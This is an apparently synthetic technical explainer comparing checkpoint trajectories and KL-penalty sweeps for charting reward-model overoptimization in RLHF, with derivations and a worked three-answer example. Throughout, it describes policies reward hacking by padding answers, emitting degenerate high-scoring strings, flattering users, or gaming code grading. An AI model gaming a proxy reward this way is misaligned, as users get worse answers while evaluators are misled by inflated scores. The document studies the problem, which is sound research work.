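# Checkpoints of one run or many runs at fixed KL penalties: two ways to chart how a policy exploits a reward model

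## What is being charted, and what are the two ways to chart it?

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns from those comparisons to score any answer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The reward model is imperfect, and a policy trained against it for long enough starts to earn high scores with bad answers. Researchers call this overoptimization, or reward hacking. They chart it either by saving copies of one policy as it trains, or by training many policies, each with a different fixed penalty for moving away from the starting model (a KL penalty), and comparing where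 each one ends up. The two charts may not look alike.

### The proxy and the gold reward

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used what is still the basic recipe for a reward model. They showed people a Reddit post with two summaries, asked which was better, and trained a model to output a single number r(x, y) for post x and summary y. Training minimizes the average of

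−log σ( r(x, preferred summary) − r(x, other summary) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance that a person prefers the first summary, a gap of 1 to about 73%, and a gap of 3 to about 95%. Only differences enter the formula, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and experimenters usually shift the scores so that the untrained policy averages zero.

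The developers then freeze this model, which serves as the proxy reward model, and train the policy to score highly on it. If they retrained the reward model halfway through, the early and late points on the chart would measure progress towards different targets.

To find out whether higher proxy scores mean better answers, an experimenter needs a second measure, called the gold reward, that the policy is never trained on. Human raters are the natural choice, and Stiennon and colleagues used them. But a chart needs many points, each averaged over many prompts, and neighbouring points differ by little, so human labels quickly become expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher,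 and they trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. Since the same model supplied the labels and later graded the policies, any gap between proxy and gold had to come from what the proxy failed to learn. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use the same design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

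A synthetic gold model may itself be wrong about what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator on pairs of Reddit stories and found that it agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They add that agreement on stories people wrote does not establish agreement on stories from a heavily optimized policy. This matters most at the right-hand end of the chart, where the policy's output is least like the evaluator's training data.

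### KL and the penalty on it

The horizontal axis of the chart is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, of the trained policy from the reference policy, written pi_0, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Draw a response from the trained policy and take the natural logarithm of how many times more probable it is under the trained policy than under pi_0. The average of that logarithm over responses, and then over prompts, is the KL, in units called nats:

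KL(pi || pi_0) = average over responses from pi of [ log pi(y|x) − log pi_0(y|x) ]

Suppose that for some prompt pi_0 gives a concise answer with probability 0.9 and a padded one with probability 0.1. A trained policy that gives each half the time has a KL of 0.51 nats. One that pads nine times in ten has a KL of 1.76, and one that always pads has a KL of 2.30. Real responses are long, and their KL values are higher. For scale, best-of-n sampling draws n answers from pi_0 and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Gao and colleagues give its KL as log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

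Training usually puts a price on this drift. The policy maximizes

expected proxy reward − beta × KL(pi || pi_0)

and beta is the KL penalty coefficient. In the example above, let the proxy score the padded answer 1 and the concise one 0. At a beta of 0.5, the half-and-half policy earns 0.5 − 0.26 = 0.24, while the policy that pads nine times in ten earns 0.9 − 0.88 = 0.02, so going further does not pay. At a beta of 0.1 the same two policies earn 0.45 and 0.72, and it does. Every beta above zero has an exact optimum, the tilted policy, which multiplies each response's probability under pi_0 by exp(proxy reward / beta) and rescales the result to sum to one.

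Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a sweep over beta on a one-billion-parameter policy in which, as expected, KL was lower at higher beta.

The effect of beta depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling both beta and every proxy score leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so a beta of 0.1 in one study is not directly comparable to a beta of 0.1 in another. Papers also use different notation. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, write lambda for the same coefficient. Aouad and colleagues use beta for its reciprocal, so a larger value in their experiments means a weaker KL penalty.

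Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the algorithm behind most of the early charts. In each short cycle, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the frozen proxy scores them, less the KL penalty. A helper network estimates the expected score, and the policy's weights move slightly so that responses that beat the estimate become more probable. A clip discourages large moves. Once a token's probability has changed by a set fraction, commonly 20%, changing it further in the same direction doesn't improve the objective. The cycle repeats with the updated policy for hundreds or thousands of rounds. The clip discourages the policy from moving far from its recent version, while beta penalizes its distance from pi_0. Gao and colleagues point out that the clip slows the growth of KL even when beta is zero.

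### The rise, the fall and the exploits

The proxy–gold curve plots proxy and gold reward against KL, or sometimes gold directly against proxy. Its usual shape has been known since Stiennon and colleagues asked people to judge policies optimized to different degrees against one reward model. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse while the predicted scores kept rising, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. Aouad and colleagues summarize the pattern by saying that gold reward grows roughly with the square root of KL up to some point, then declines.

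Length is the simplest explanation for both halves. Within the range of summaries that people compared, longer ones often cover more of the post, and Stiennon and colleagues attribute to length about a third of the gap between their largest feedback-trained policy and its supervised counterpart. The reward model learned this pattern but gave length too much weight. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy under mild pressure writes somewhat fuller summaries and improves on both measures. Under strong pressure it pads its summaries, and the proxy score continues to rise while the summaries become no more useful to the reader, or less so. Gao and colleagues mention in passing that they saw the same thing in other experiments, where optimized policies wrote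 very long answers when people would have wanted short ones.

An exploit here is a kind of output, such as padding or confident nonsense, that the proxy scores well above its gold reward. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n selection gave to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n at 10, the answer was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n at 100, it was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n at 30,000, the answer concerned potholes, and the gold score had recovered to 0.55. Results from a single riddle are noisy, so the curve has to average over many prompts.

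A proxy can have several exploits, and they need not appear together. The onset of an exploit is the point at which its share of outputs first passes a stated threshold. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines it as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs cheat. The paper studies reinforcement learning on coding problems, where the policy games the grading of its code and no learned reward model is involved. Onsets were noisy even between runs with identical settings. Predicting the median onset of five runs from the median of five others gave an average error of about 24%. Training steps cannot be compared across separate runs that end at different betas, so an onset must be expressed as a KL value to appear on both kinds of chart.

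### Two procedures and a hybrid

The first method produces a checkpoint trajectory, a chart of one policy over time.

1. Train the proxy on comparisons, freeze it, and set aside a fixed set of test prompts.
2. Start a single PPO run from pi_0, with beta at zero or small enough that the policy will drift far.
3. Save a copy of the policy, a checkpoint, at regular intervals.
4. Have each checkpoint answer the test prompts, and record its KL from pi_0, its mean proxy reward, its mean gold reward and the share of outputs that show each exploit.
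5. Plot the checkpoints in order and read the curve as one of rising optimization.

The second method, the fixed-coefficient sweep, charts many policies, each at the end of its own run.

1. Prepare the same frozen proxy and the same test prompts.
2. Choose a grid of betas, from large (a policy close to pi_0) to small.
3. For each beta, start a separate run from pi_0 and hold that beta constant throughout.
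4. Continue each run until it converges, meaning that its penalized reward and its KL have both stopped changing with further training.
5. Score only the final policy of each run, on the same quantities as before.
6. Plot one point per beta.

Earlier work has used both methods. Stiennon and colleagues varied the KL penalty coefficient, beta, and used human raters as the gold reward, so their experiment was roughly a sweep. Gao and colleagues set beta to zero in all but one group of their reinforcement learning experiments and tracked the policy as KL grew.

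Many published plots combine the two procedures, putting checkpoints from throughout several runs with different penalties on one pair of axes. The reward–KL plot in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, draws on 22 runs, each evaluated every 100 training steps until convergence. Its PPO runs used different target KLs (3, 6, 9 or 12) instead of a constant beta. With a target, the program typically adjusts beta during training. *PowerGenie* (2026), a project on the automated design of power converters, multiplies beta by exp(a × (KL − target)) at each update, so beta rises whenever KL exceeds the target. In the reward–KL plots of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, each PPO point is also a checkpoint.

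In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies on preference pairs at seven betas and three model sizes. They plotted the final policies alone, then plotted them again with four intermediate checkpoints from each run. Adding the checkpoints gives more points from the same runs, but fitting a single curve through all of them relies on the disputed assumption that a half-trained policy at a small beta is interchangeable with a finished policy at a larger one when their KL matches.

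### Why "converged" needs a test

The sweep depends on its fourth step, which is easy to get wrong. Gao and colleagues tracked KL through training at several penalties and found that it levelled off at the higher ones but was still climbing at the low ones when the runs ended. The "final" policy from a run that hasn't levelled off is just its last checkpoint, and its position on the chart depends on when the run was stopped. A sweep made of such runs is a set of trajectory endpoints, so its agreement with a trajectory would be weak evidence that the two methods match. The preference-pair experiments have the same problem, since Rafailov and colleagues stopped every run after one pass through the data. Their runs with loose KL constraints did best after about a quarter of that pass, then got worse as KL kept rising.

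A policy can keep changing after its penalized reward levels off. Suppose that at a beta of 0.1 the policy moves from a KL of 20 nats to 25 and gains 0.5 in proxy reward. The penalty also grows by 0.5, so the penalized reward stays flat, and the run looks finished on a dashboard that shows only that number. Meanwhile the policy has moved five nats, quite possibly past the peak of the gold curve. The definition therefore also requires KL to settle. A run can also stall without converging, for instance because its schedule has cut the weight updates almost to nothing. The practical test is to keep training without letting the updates shrink, and to check that the point on the chart doesn't move.

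### What hangs on the choice

If gold reward depends only on how far a policy has drifted from its starting point, the two charts must match, and one long run can replace a sweep. Gao and colleagues reported something close to this in their setting, but warned that it might be sensitive to hyperparameters. If the path the policy took also matters, the peak gold reward during one run could mislead a developer who plans to deploy a converged policy at a chosen KL penalty, beta.

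Two curves can overlap even when the policies' outputs differ, so the order in which exploits appear has to be compared separately. Suppose that along a single run's trajectory, padding passes its threshold at 5 nats and flattery of the user passes its threshold at 12. A team might reasonably build its padding detector first. But padding may have come early only because PPO finds it easily, so the team would want to know whether it also appears first in the converged policies of a sweep, ordered from large beta to small.

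The trajectory takes less compute, however. A grid of eight betas requires eight full runs instead of one, and the runs at small beta, which reach the declining part of the curve, are also the slowest to settle.

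## Why might the two methods be expected to agree?

One run could replace a grid of eight because, with an idealized optimizer, a policy trained with a small KL penalty beta passes through the final policy for every larger beta. The proof assumes that the policy can take any form, that each update uses the exact expected reward, and that the optimizer measures its steps in KL. PPO on a neural network satisfies none of these assumptions exactly.

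### The best policy at a fixed beta

Take a single prompt, and let the policy be a free distribution, meaning that any set of probabilities over the possible responses is available to it. The tilted policy at a given beta is

pi_beta(y) = pi_0(y) × exp(r(y) / beta) / Z

where r(y) is the proxy score of response y, and Z is the sum of pi_0(y) × exp(r(y) / beta) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why nothing beats it, take logarithms and solve for the score:

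r(y) = beta × [ log pi_beta(y) − log pi_0(y) + log Z ]

Now put this into the penalized reward of an arbitrary policy pi. The terms in log pi_0 cancel, which leaves

expected proxy reward − beta × KL(pi || pi_0) = beta × log Z − beta × KL(pi || pi_beta)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. KL is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so only the tilted policy maximizes the penalized reward. Any other policy falls short of that maximum by beta times its KL from the tilted policy.

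In the padding example, pi_0 pads one answer in ten, and the proxy scores a padded answer 1 and a concise one 0. The formula gives these optima:

| beta | Share of padded answers (also the expected proxy reward) | KL from pi_0, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 2.30 |

The half-and-half policy, which looked good at a beta of 0.5, turns out to be about 0.002 short of the best possible penalized reward.

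Statisticians call this distribution the Gibbs posterior. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses it to choose among prediction rules. A prior over the rules takes the place of pi_0, and each rule's error on the data, with the sign reversed, takes the place of the proxy score.

The penalty applies to the KL averaged over prompts, so the optimal policy tilts every prompt's distribution with the same beta. It drifts further on prompts where the proxy's scores for the likely answers are more spread out.

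### Proxy reward and KL rise together

The rest is easier in terms of s = 1/beta, the strength of the tilt, which grows as the penalty weakens. Differentiating log Z by s gives the expected proxy reward under the tilted policy, and differentiating again gives the variance of the proxy score under that policy. Since the KL of the tilted policy equals s × (expected proxy reward) − log Z, two results follow:

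d(expected proxy reward) / ds = variance of r

d(KL) / ds = s × variance of r

A variance can't be negative, so lowering beta raises both quantities as long as the policy still produces answers with different scores. Dividing the first line by the second shows that the slope of proxy reward against KL is exactly beta. The ideal curve is therefore steep near pi_0 and flattens as KL grows. At a beta of 0.1, proxy reward rises by only 0.1 per nat of KL.

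The curve also gives the highest proxy reward that any policy can reach at each KL. Two policies with the same KL have the same penalty, so a policy with the tilted policy's KL but a higher proxy reward would also have a higher penalized reward, which the derivation above rules out. A policy that matches the tilted policy on both KL and proxy reward must be the tilted policy.

This last result is weaker in practice than it sounds, because a checkpoint close to the ceiling on the chart can still behave very differently from the tilted policy. At matched KL, a checkpoint pi falls short of the tilted policy pi_beta in proxy reward by beta × KL(pi || pi_beta). If beta is 0.1 and the checkpoint sits 0.05 below the ceiling, a gap that noise could easily hide, the checkpoint is half a nat from the tilted policy. Two distributions that far apart can differ on nearly half of their outputs.

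### Why an ideal run passes through the same policies

Ordinary gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how far the model's parameters move. Natural policy gradient measures it by the KL between the policy before the step and the policy after. For a free distribution, a natural-gradient step of size eta from the current policy pi_t leads to the policy that maximizes

expected proxy reward − (1/eta) × KL(pi || pi_t)

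This is the problem already solved above, with pi_t in place of pi_0 and 1/eta in place of beta. The next policy is therefore proportional to pi_t × exp(eta × r). Each step multiplies by the same factor, so after t steps

pi_t is proportional to pi_0 × exp(eta × t × r)

and that is the tilted policy at beta = 1/(eta × t). With eta at 0.1, the run in the padding example reaches the first row of the table at step 10, the second at step 20, the third at step 40 and the last at step 100. A developer who saves those four checkpoints has the whole sweep, without ever having set a penalty.

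Paik and colleagues prove this equality for exponentiated gradient descent, the usual name in statistics for the multiplicative update. Their proof assumes a constant step size, a start at the prior and a loss that is linear in the probabilities. Expected proxy reward is linear because it is a sum of probabilities times fixed scores. Its gradient is therefore the same at every step, so only the sum of the step sizes matters, and the equality would hold even if the step sizes varied.

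The match also depends on the kind of gradient. When a distribution has a separate logit for each response, an ordinary gradient step changes each logit in proportion to that response's current probability. If two responses have equal proxy scores but one is a hundred times rarer, the rarer one's logit changes by a hundredth as much, whereas the tilted policy would raise both probabilities by the same factor. Ordinary gradient ascent on the proxy therefore takes a different path.

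### A penalty slows the run and caps it

Many real runs, including those in a sweep, have a penalty switched on throughout. Let the steps become very small, so that time t runs continuously, and call the coefficient beta_0. The natural-gradient run then obeys

d/dt log(pi / pi_0) = r − beta_0 × log(pi / pi_0) + a constant

where the constant is the same for every response and only keeps the probabilities summing to one. The solution that starts at pi_0 is

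log(pi / pi_0) = r × (1 − exp(−beta_0 × t)) / beta_0 + a constant

So the log-ratio is still the proxy score times a number, and every checkpoint is still a tilted policy, with strength (1 − exp(−beta_0 t)) / beta_0. Early in the run this strength is close to t, as it would be without a penalty. Later it levels off at 1/beta_0, the strength of the converged policy for that coefficient.

With beta_0 at 0.25, the penalized run can't exceed a strength of 4. It reaches a strength of 2 at a time of about 2.8, compared with 2 for an unpenalized run. It reaches 3.9 at about 14.8, compared with 3.9 for an unpenalized run. A penalized run comes within 5% of its cap after a time of about 3/beta_0, so halving beta_0 doubles that time. This may be why Gao and colleagues' low-penalty runs were still drifting when training stopped.

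The result also holds if beta changes during the run. The strength s then follows ds/dt = 1 − beta(t) × s, so it can fall as well as rise, but the policy is still a tilted policy at every moment. A program that adjusts beta to hit a target KL would move an ideal policy back and forth along one curve.

### A test for real runs, and what it leaves out

Under these assumptions, the proxy–KL curve depends only on pi_0 and the proxy reward model. Beta, step size and the length of training determine only how far along the curve a run gets. One can check this by plotting proxy reward against KL for the checkpoints of several runs that differ only in beta. If the curves differ by more than sampling noise, at least some of the runs have left the tilted family. The runs with lower curves certainly have, and the run with the highest curve may have too, because the maximum proxy reward achievable at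 each KL could be higher still. Matching curves are weaker evidence that the runs stayed in the family, because every run could fall short of that maximum by a similar amount. Gao and colleagues' PPO runs at several penalties allow this check.

Gold reward has no such ceiling. Along the tilted family, the derivative of expected gold reward with respect to s is the within-prompt covariance between gold and proxy scores over the tilted policy's answers. Gold reward rises while answers with higher proxy scores also tend to have higher gold scores, peaks where the covariance reaches zero, and falls once it becomes negative. The negative correlation that Stiennon and colleagues measured in heavily optimized summaries corresponds to this decline.

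So if a trajectory and a sweep both stay on the family, their gold curves coincide, because both have the same policy at each KL. Once either leaves the family, either one could have the higher gold reward. The policy with the highest proxy reward at a given KL may have a lower gold reward than a policy that has optimized the proxy less efficiently. An example of this needs at least three possible answers, because with only two, the KL fixes how often a drifting policy pads.

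### What statisticians know about the same question

Statisticians have two standard ways to stop a model from fitting the noise in its data. One is to penalize large parameters and solve the penalized problem completely. The solutions across many penalty weights form the regularization path. The other is to fit with no penalty and stop early. The successive states of that fit form the optimization path. A fixed-coefficient sweep is a regularization path, and a checkpoint trajectory with beta at zero is an optimization path. Most of this literature penalizes the squared distance of the parameters from their starting point rather than KL.

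The two paths are identical only in special cases. *Connecting Optimization and Regularization Paths* (Suggala, Prasad and Ravikumar, 2018) bounds the distance between them for gradient descent with infinitely small steps on losses that are smooth and strongly convex, meaning that their curvature in every direction stays between two positive limits. The bound is zero when the two limits are equal and grows as the curvature becomes less even.

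The two methods can divide their movement between directions differently. Suppose a loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, with the minimum one unit away in both. After a time of 10, gradient descent has covered more than 99.9% of the distance in the steep direction and 63% in the flat one. A penalty weight of 0.058 also gives 63% in the flat direction, but only 94.5% in the steep one. No single weight matches gradient descent in both directions, because gradient descent nearly finishes the steep direction before it gets far in the flat one.

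Zhu and Liu (2021), in *An algorithmic view of ℓ2 regularization and some path-following algorithms*, derive an algorithm that follows the squared-distance path exactly for any convex loss with a continuous second derivative. The algorithm blends gradient descent with Newton's method, which rescales each direction by its curvature. It is almost pure gradient descent near the start and becomes almost pure Newton as the penalty weakens. If reinforcement learning behaves similarly, a trajectory should be a good guide to a sweep at low KL and a worse one at higher KL, where gold reward is falling and the chart matters most. Zhu and Liu also prove that weakening the penalty never shrinks the parameters and never raises the loss, which corresponds to KL and proxy reward rising together as beta falls.

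Expected proxy reward doesn't satisfy the strong convexity assumption even when the policy can be any distribution, because it is linear in the probabilities. The exact match in that case comes from the KL step and the KL penalty measuring distance in the same way. As a function of a neural network's weights, expected reward isn't even convex. Suggala and colleagues extend their theorem to optimizers that measure steps differently, but the extension needs a smooth distance measure. They point out that KL isn't smooth over the whole space, so the constant in their bound depends on where the run starts and where the minimum lies. Without a penalty, the best policy for a proxy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answers. This drives the other probabilities to zero, where KL is least smooth.

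Without strong convexity, the two paths can end at different points. As the penalty weakens, the penalized solutions always approach the minimizer nearest the start, but gradient descent may not. Suggala and colleagues give an example with a convex loss in two variables.

The clearest bound on how far apart the two paths can get comes from Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. Their result applies to any smooth convex loss, provided the parameters start at zero and the step size eta is below a limit set by the smoothness. It compares the parameters after t steps with the solution at penalty weight 1/(eta × t), the same conversion as in the policy derivation. The two parameter vectors point within 45 degrees of each other, and the length of one is between 0.585 and 3.415 times the length of the other.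 These bounds hold at every stopping time, but they are loose, so one chart would be only a rough guide to the other.

Wu and colleagues then look at data that a straight boundary separates perfectly, where the parameters grow without limit on both paths. The direction perpendicular to the widest-margin boundary is a weighted sum of the examples, and the support vectors here are the examples with nonzero weight. The distance between the paths shrinks to zero if the support vectors span the same space as the full dataset, but it can grow to infinity if they don't. The counterexample has just two data points, which are equally close to the boundary, but only one has nonzero weight. The distance grows extremely slowly. Its proven lower bound increases as the logarithm of the logarithm of the parameter length, which is about 2.6 at a length of one million, before a constant factor. An experimenter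 with a finite budget could easily mistake these paths for parallel ones.

Qian and Qian (2019), in *On the connections between algorithmic regularization and penalization for convex losses*, give a geometric condition that an optimization path must meet to be the regularization path of some penalty. At each point on the path, a flat surface touches the loss contour. Every point on the path with a higher loss must lie on the uphill side of that surface, and some region must lie on the uphill side of all these surfaces. The condition is also very nearly sufficient. If a finite set of checkpoints meets it, some convex penalty produces them all exactly, and if a continuous path meets it, some convex penalty produces a path as close to it as desired.

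Qian and Qian construct the penalty to fit the path, which limits what their result implies for reinforcement learning. Their theorem requires a convex loss with a minimum inside an open region, which expected proxy reward over a set of probabilities doesn't strictly have. Read loosely, though, the condition is almost automatic for a linear loss, and any run whose proxy reward keeps rising would meet it. A PPO trajectory may well be equivalent to a sweep over some penalty, but that penalty is unknown and depends on how the optimizer behaves. A developer who deploys with a KL penalty needs to know whether the penalty implied by the trajectory is also KL.

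Some papers compare the quality of the results rather than the paths, which is closer to asking about gold reward. Paik and colleagues cite a theorem by Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani for least-squares regression: gradient descent stopped at time T has at most 1.69 times the prediction error of the penalized fit with weight 1/T. *Don't relax* (Matet, Rosasco and colleagues, 2017) studies the recovery of a signal from noisy linear measurements. Its error bound for early stopping is proportional to the square root of the noise level, as it is for penalization, and early stopping takes much less computation. In both problems the error comes from random or bounded noise in data about the right target. A reward model's errors can be systematic, and a policy can learn to exploit them, so neither guarantee carries over to gold reward.

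Even for a free distribution, the two methods match exactly only if the objective is linear. The bonus for varied answers that some developers add to PPO makes the objective curved. For curved convex losses, Paik and colleagues can only bound the early-stopped solution between two penalized ones. For KL-type steps from a uniform start, the two penalty weights may differ by a factor on the order of log d, where d is the number of candidates. For 100-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, log d is about 1,080. Their regression experiments showed much closer agreement than such bounds guarantee, though with far fewer candidates than a language model has.

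### Where PPO departs from the ideal run

In the ideal update, an answer's log-probability rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average, so an answer 3 points above average gains six times as much as one 0.5 above. But if PPO clips at 20% and runs enough updates in a cycle to reach that limit, the tokens of both answers stop near a 20% gain in probability, and the moderately good answer rises almost as fast as the excellent one.

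PPO also learns only from answers it has sampled. Suppose pi_0 gives a particular answer once in a billion tries, and the proxy scores it 3 points above everything else. At a beta of 0.1, the tilt multiplies that answer's relative weight by exp(30), about ten trillion, so the tilted policy gives almost nothing else. A PPO run that samples a million responses to that prompt has about one chance in a thousand of sampling the answer while the policy is still near pi_0. KL and penalized reward can therefore level off without the run ever sampling the exploit.

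Uneven progress across prompts also lowers the proxy reward at a given KL. The ideal run tilts every prompt equally at each step, but a network may learn to pad on some kinds of question before others. Suppose two prompts both match the padding example, and the policy has reached a strength of 4 on one and hasn't moved on the other. It pads 48% of the time on average, with an average KL of 0.79. With a KL of 0.79 on each prompt, it would pad 62% of the time on both, so the uneven policy is well below the ceiling. It is a tilted policy on each prompt alone, but no single strength fits both.

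The shared weights that keep the policy from changing independently on each prompt also affect the sweep. If the network can't represent the tilted policy at a given beta, it can at best reach a nearby policy, and which one it reaches may depend on the path training takes, because the optimization problem isn't convex in the weights. A sweep trained with PPO therefore isn't guaranteed to produce the tilted policies, even if every run converges.

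## How can they disagree even in a simple case?

Three possible answers are enough to make the two methods disagree widely at the same KL. Suppose a single prompt has these:

| Answer | Probability under pi_0 | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Padded | 0.0999 | 1 | 1 |
| Degenerate string | 0.0001 | 3 | −3 |

The padded answer really is a little better than the ordinary one, just as human raters often preferred fuller summaries. The degenerate string represents something like one phrase repeated down the page. Nothing in the proxy's training data resembled it, and its high score is a mistake.

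### What each beta converges to

At 1/beta = 3 the tilted policy's multipliers, exp(proxy score / beta), are 1 for the ordinary answer, 20.1 for the padded one and 8,103 for the string. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives weights of 0.900, 2.007 and 0.810, which sum to 3.717, so the policy gives the ordinary answer 24% of the time, the padded answer 54% and the string 22%. Expected proxy reward is 0.540 + 3 × 0.218 = 1.19, and expected gold reward is 0.540 − 3 × 0.218 = −0.11. The KL is 3 × 1.194 − log 3.717 = 2.27 nats.

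| 1/beta | Ordinary | Padded | String | KL | Proxy | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pi_0) | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.01% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 76.7% | 23.1% | 0.2% | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 53.6% | 44.0% | 2.4% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 24.2% | 54.0% | 21.8% | 2.27 | 1.19 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 4.0% | 24.1% | 71.9% | 6.48 | 2.40 | −1.92 |

Gold reward peaks at 0.37 when 1/beta is about 2.07, which gives a KL of 0.56 nats. The string's share is still below 3% there, but each occurrence lowers gold reward by three points, and its share is growing much faster than padding's. Gold reward turns negative at a KL of about 2 nats.

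### What ordinary gradient ascent does

Now train the same policy on the proxy with no KL penalty, using softmax policy gradient. The policy has one adjustable number per answer, a logit, and each probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. For a single prompt, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write the update as

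change in logit of y = step size × pi(y) × ( r(y) − average proxy reward )

The bracket is the answer's advantage, the amount by which it beats the policy's current average. At the start the average is 0.1002. The padded answer's logit rises at 0.0999 × 0.8998 = 0.0899, and the string's at 0.0001 × 2.8998 = 0.00029. The padded answer's logit therefore rises about 310 times faster, although the string's advantage is more than three times as large. The ideal natural-gradient run described in the previous section does not slow down low-probability answers in this way. Mei, Xiao and colleagues point out in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* that deleting the factor pi(y), the answer's probability, from the update turns it into the multiplicative rule that follows the tilted policies.

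If the steps are very small and time t is the sum of the step sizes, an ideal natural-gradient run at time t is at 1/beta = t. The softmax run pads with probability 50% at t = 6.6 and 99% at t = 61, then stays at almost pure padding until about t = 370,000. The string's share then rises from 1% to 99% within about 54 units of time, and KL settles at 9.2 nats, which is −log 0.0001.

The next table compares checkpoints from this run with converged policies at matched KL.

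| KL | Time of checkpoint | Checkpoint proxy | Checkpoint gold | 1/beta of converged policy | Converged proxy | Converged gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 4.0 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 0.51 | 6.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 2.27 | 137 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3 | 1.19 | −0.11 |
| 5.06 | about 370,000 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 3.67 | 2.03 | −1.31 |

At 2.27 nats the checkpoint pads 99.6% of the time. It has a sixth less proxy reward than the converged policy and 1.1 points more gold. In the sweep, gold reward falls from about half a nat onwards. Along the trajectory it climbs steadily to its highest possible value, so a developer with only the trajectory would conclude that this proxy tolerates heavy optimization. For anyone who plans to deploy a converged policy, the trajectory therefore makes the reward model look much safer than it is.

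The gap at 0.51 nats worries me mainly because an experimenter could easily miss it. The gold rewards differ by 0.13, but the proxy rewards differ by only 0.014, so overlaying the proxy–KL curves, the check suggested in the previous section, would probably not reveal the gap at ordinary noise levels.

Regular checkpointing would also leave a gap in the chart. A hundred checkpoints spread evenly over a run of 400,000 units are 4,000 units apart, and the whole jump to the string takes far less time than that. The points would probably cluster at 2.3 and 9.2 nats, with none in between.

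The direction of the error depends on the gold scores I chose. If I reverse the sign of every gold score, so that padding is the harmful answer and the rare string is excellent, the checkpoint at 2.27 nats has a gold reward of −1.00, against +0.11 for the converged policy. The trajectory then makes the proxy look worse than it is. Softmax policy gradient favours answers that pi_0 already gives often. This makes the proxy look better than it is only if the proxy's worst errors are on rare answers, which seems likely because a reward model has little or no training data on them.

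### Why the run stays on padding for so long

While some ordinary answers remain, the average proxy reward is just below 1, so the padded answer still has a small positive advantage. Its probability is close to 1, so its logit is updated by nearly the full advantage. The string's advantage is about 2, but its tiny probability makes the update to its logit much smaller. The padded answer's logit therefore grows faster, and the string's probability, after briefly rising to about 1.7 in 10,000, falls to about 1.5 in a million.

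For three answers, Mei and colleagues work out when this turns round. The best answer's logit starts to outpace the middle one's, near the middle one's corner, when

pi(best) / pi(worst) ≥ ( r(middle) − r(worst) ) / ( 2 × ( r(best) − r(middle) ) )

Here the right-hand side is 1/4, so the string can't recover until the ordinary answer's share has dropped below four times its own. Their simulation shows the same behaviour. It had three answers with scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The policy moved to the second-best answer and took more than 7,000 steps to leave it. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy was close to the optimum within 100 steps.

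Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this self-trapping. They trace it to the answers that score below the current favourite, because these lower the average and so give the favourite a positive advantage. Without the ordinary answer in the example, padding would have no positive advantage.

How the wait depends on rarity differs between the two situations. The *Gravitational Pull* paper proves that some starting points need a time of at least C / (score gap × initial probability of the best answer), where C is a constant. In its experiments, where every wrong answer had the same score, the waiting time grew in inverse proportion to that initial probability. In the three-answer example it grows with the inverse square. The waiting time is approximately

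pi_0(ordinary) × pi_0(padded) / ( 24 × pi_0(string)² )

which comes to about 375,000. A string ten times rarer would wait a hundred times longer.

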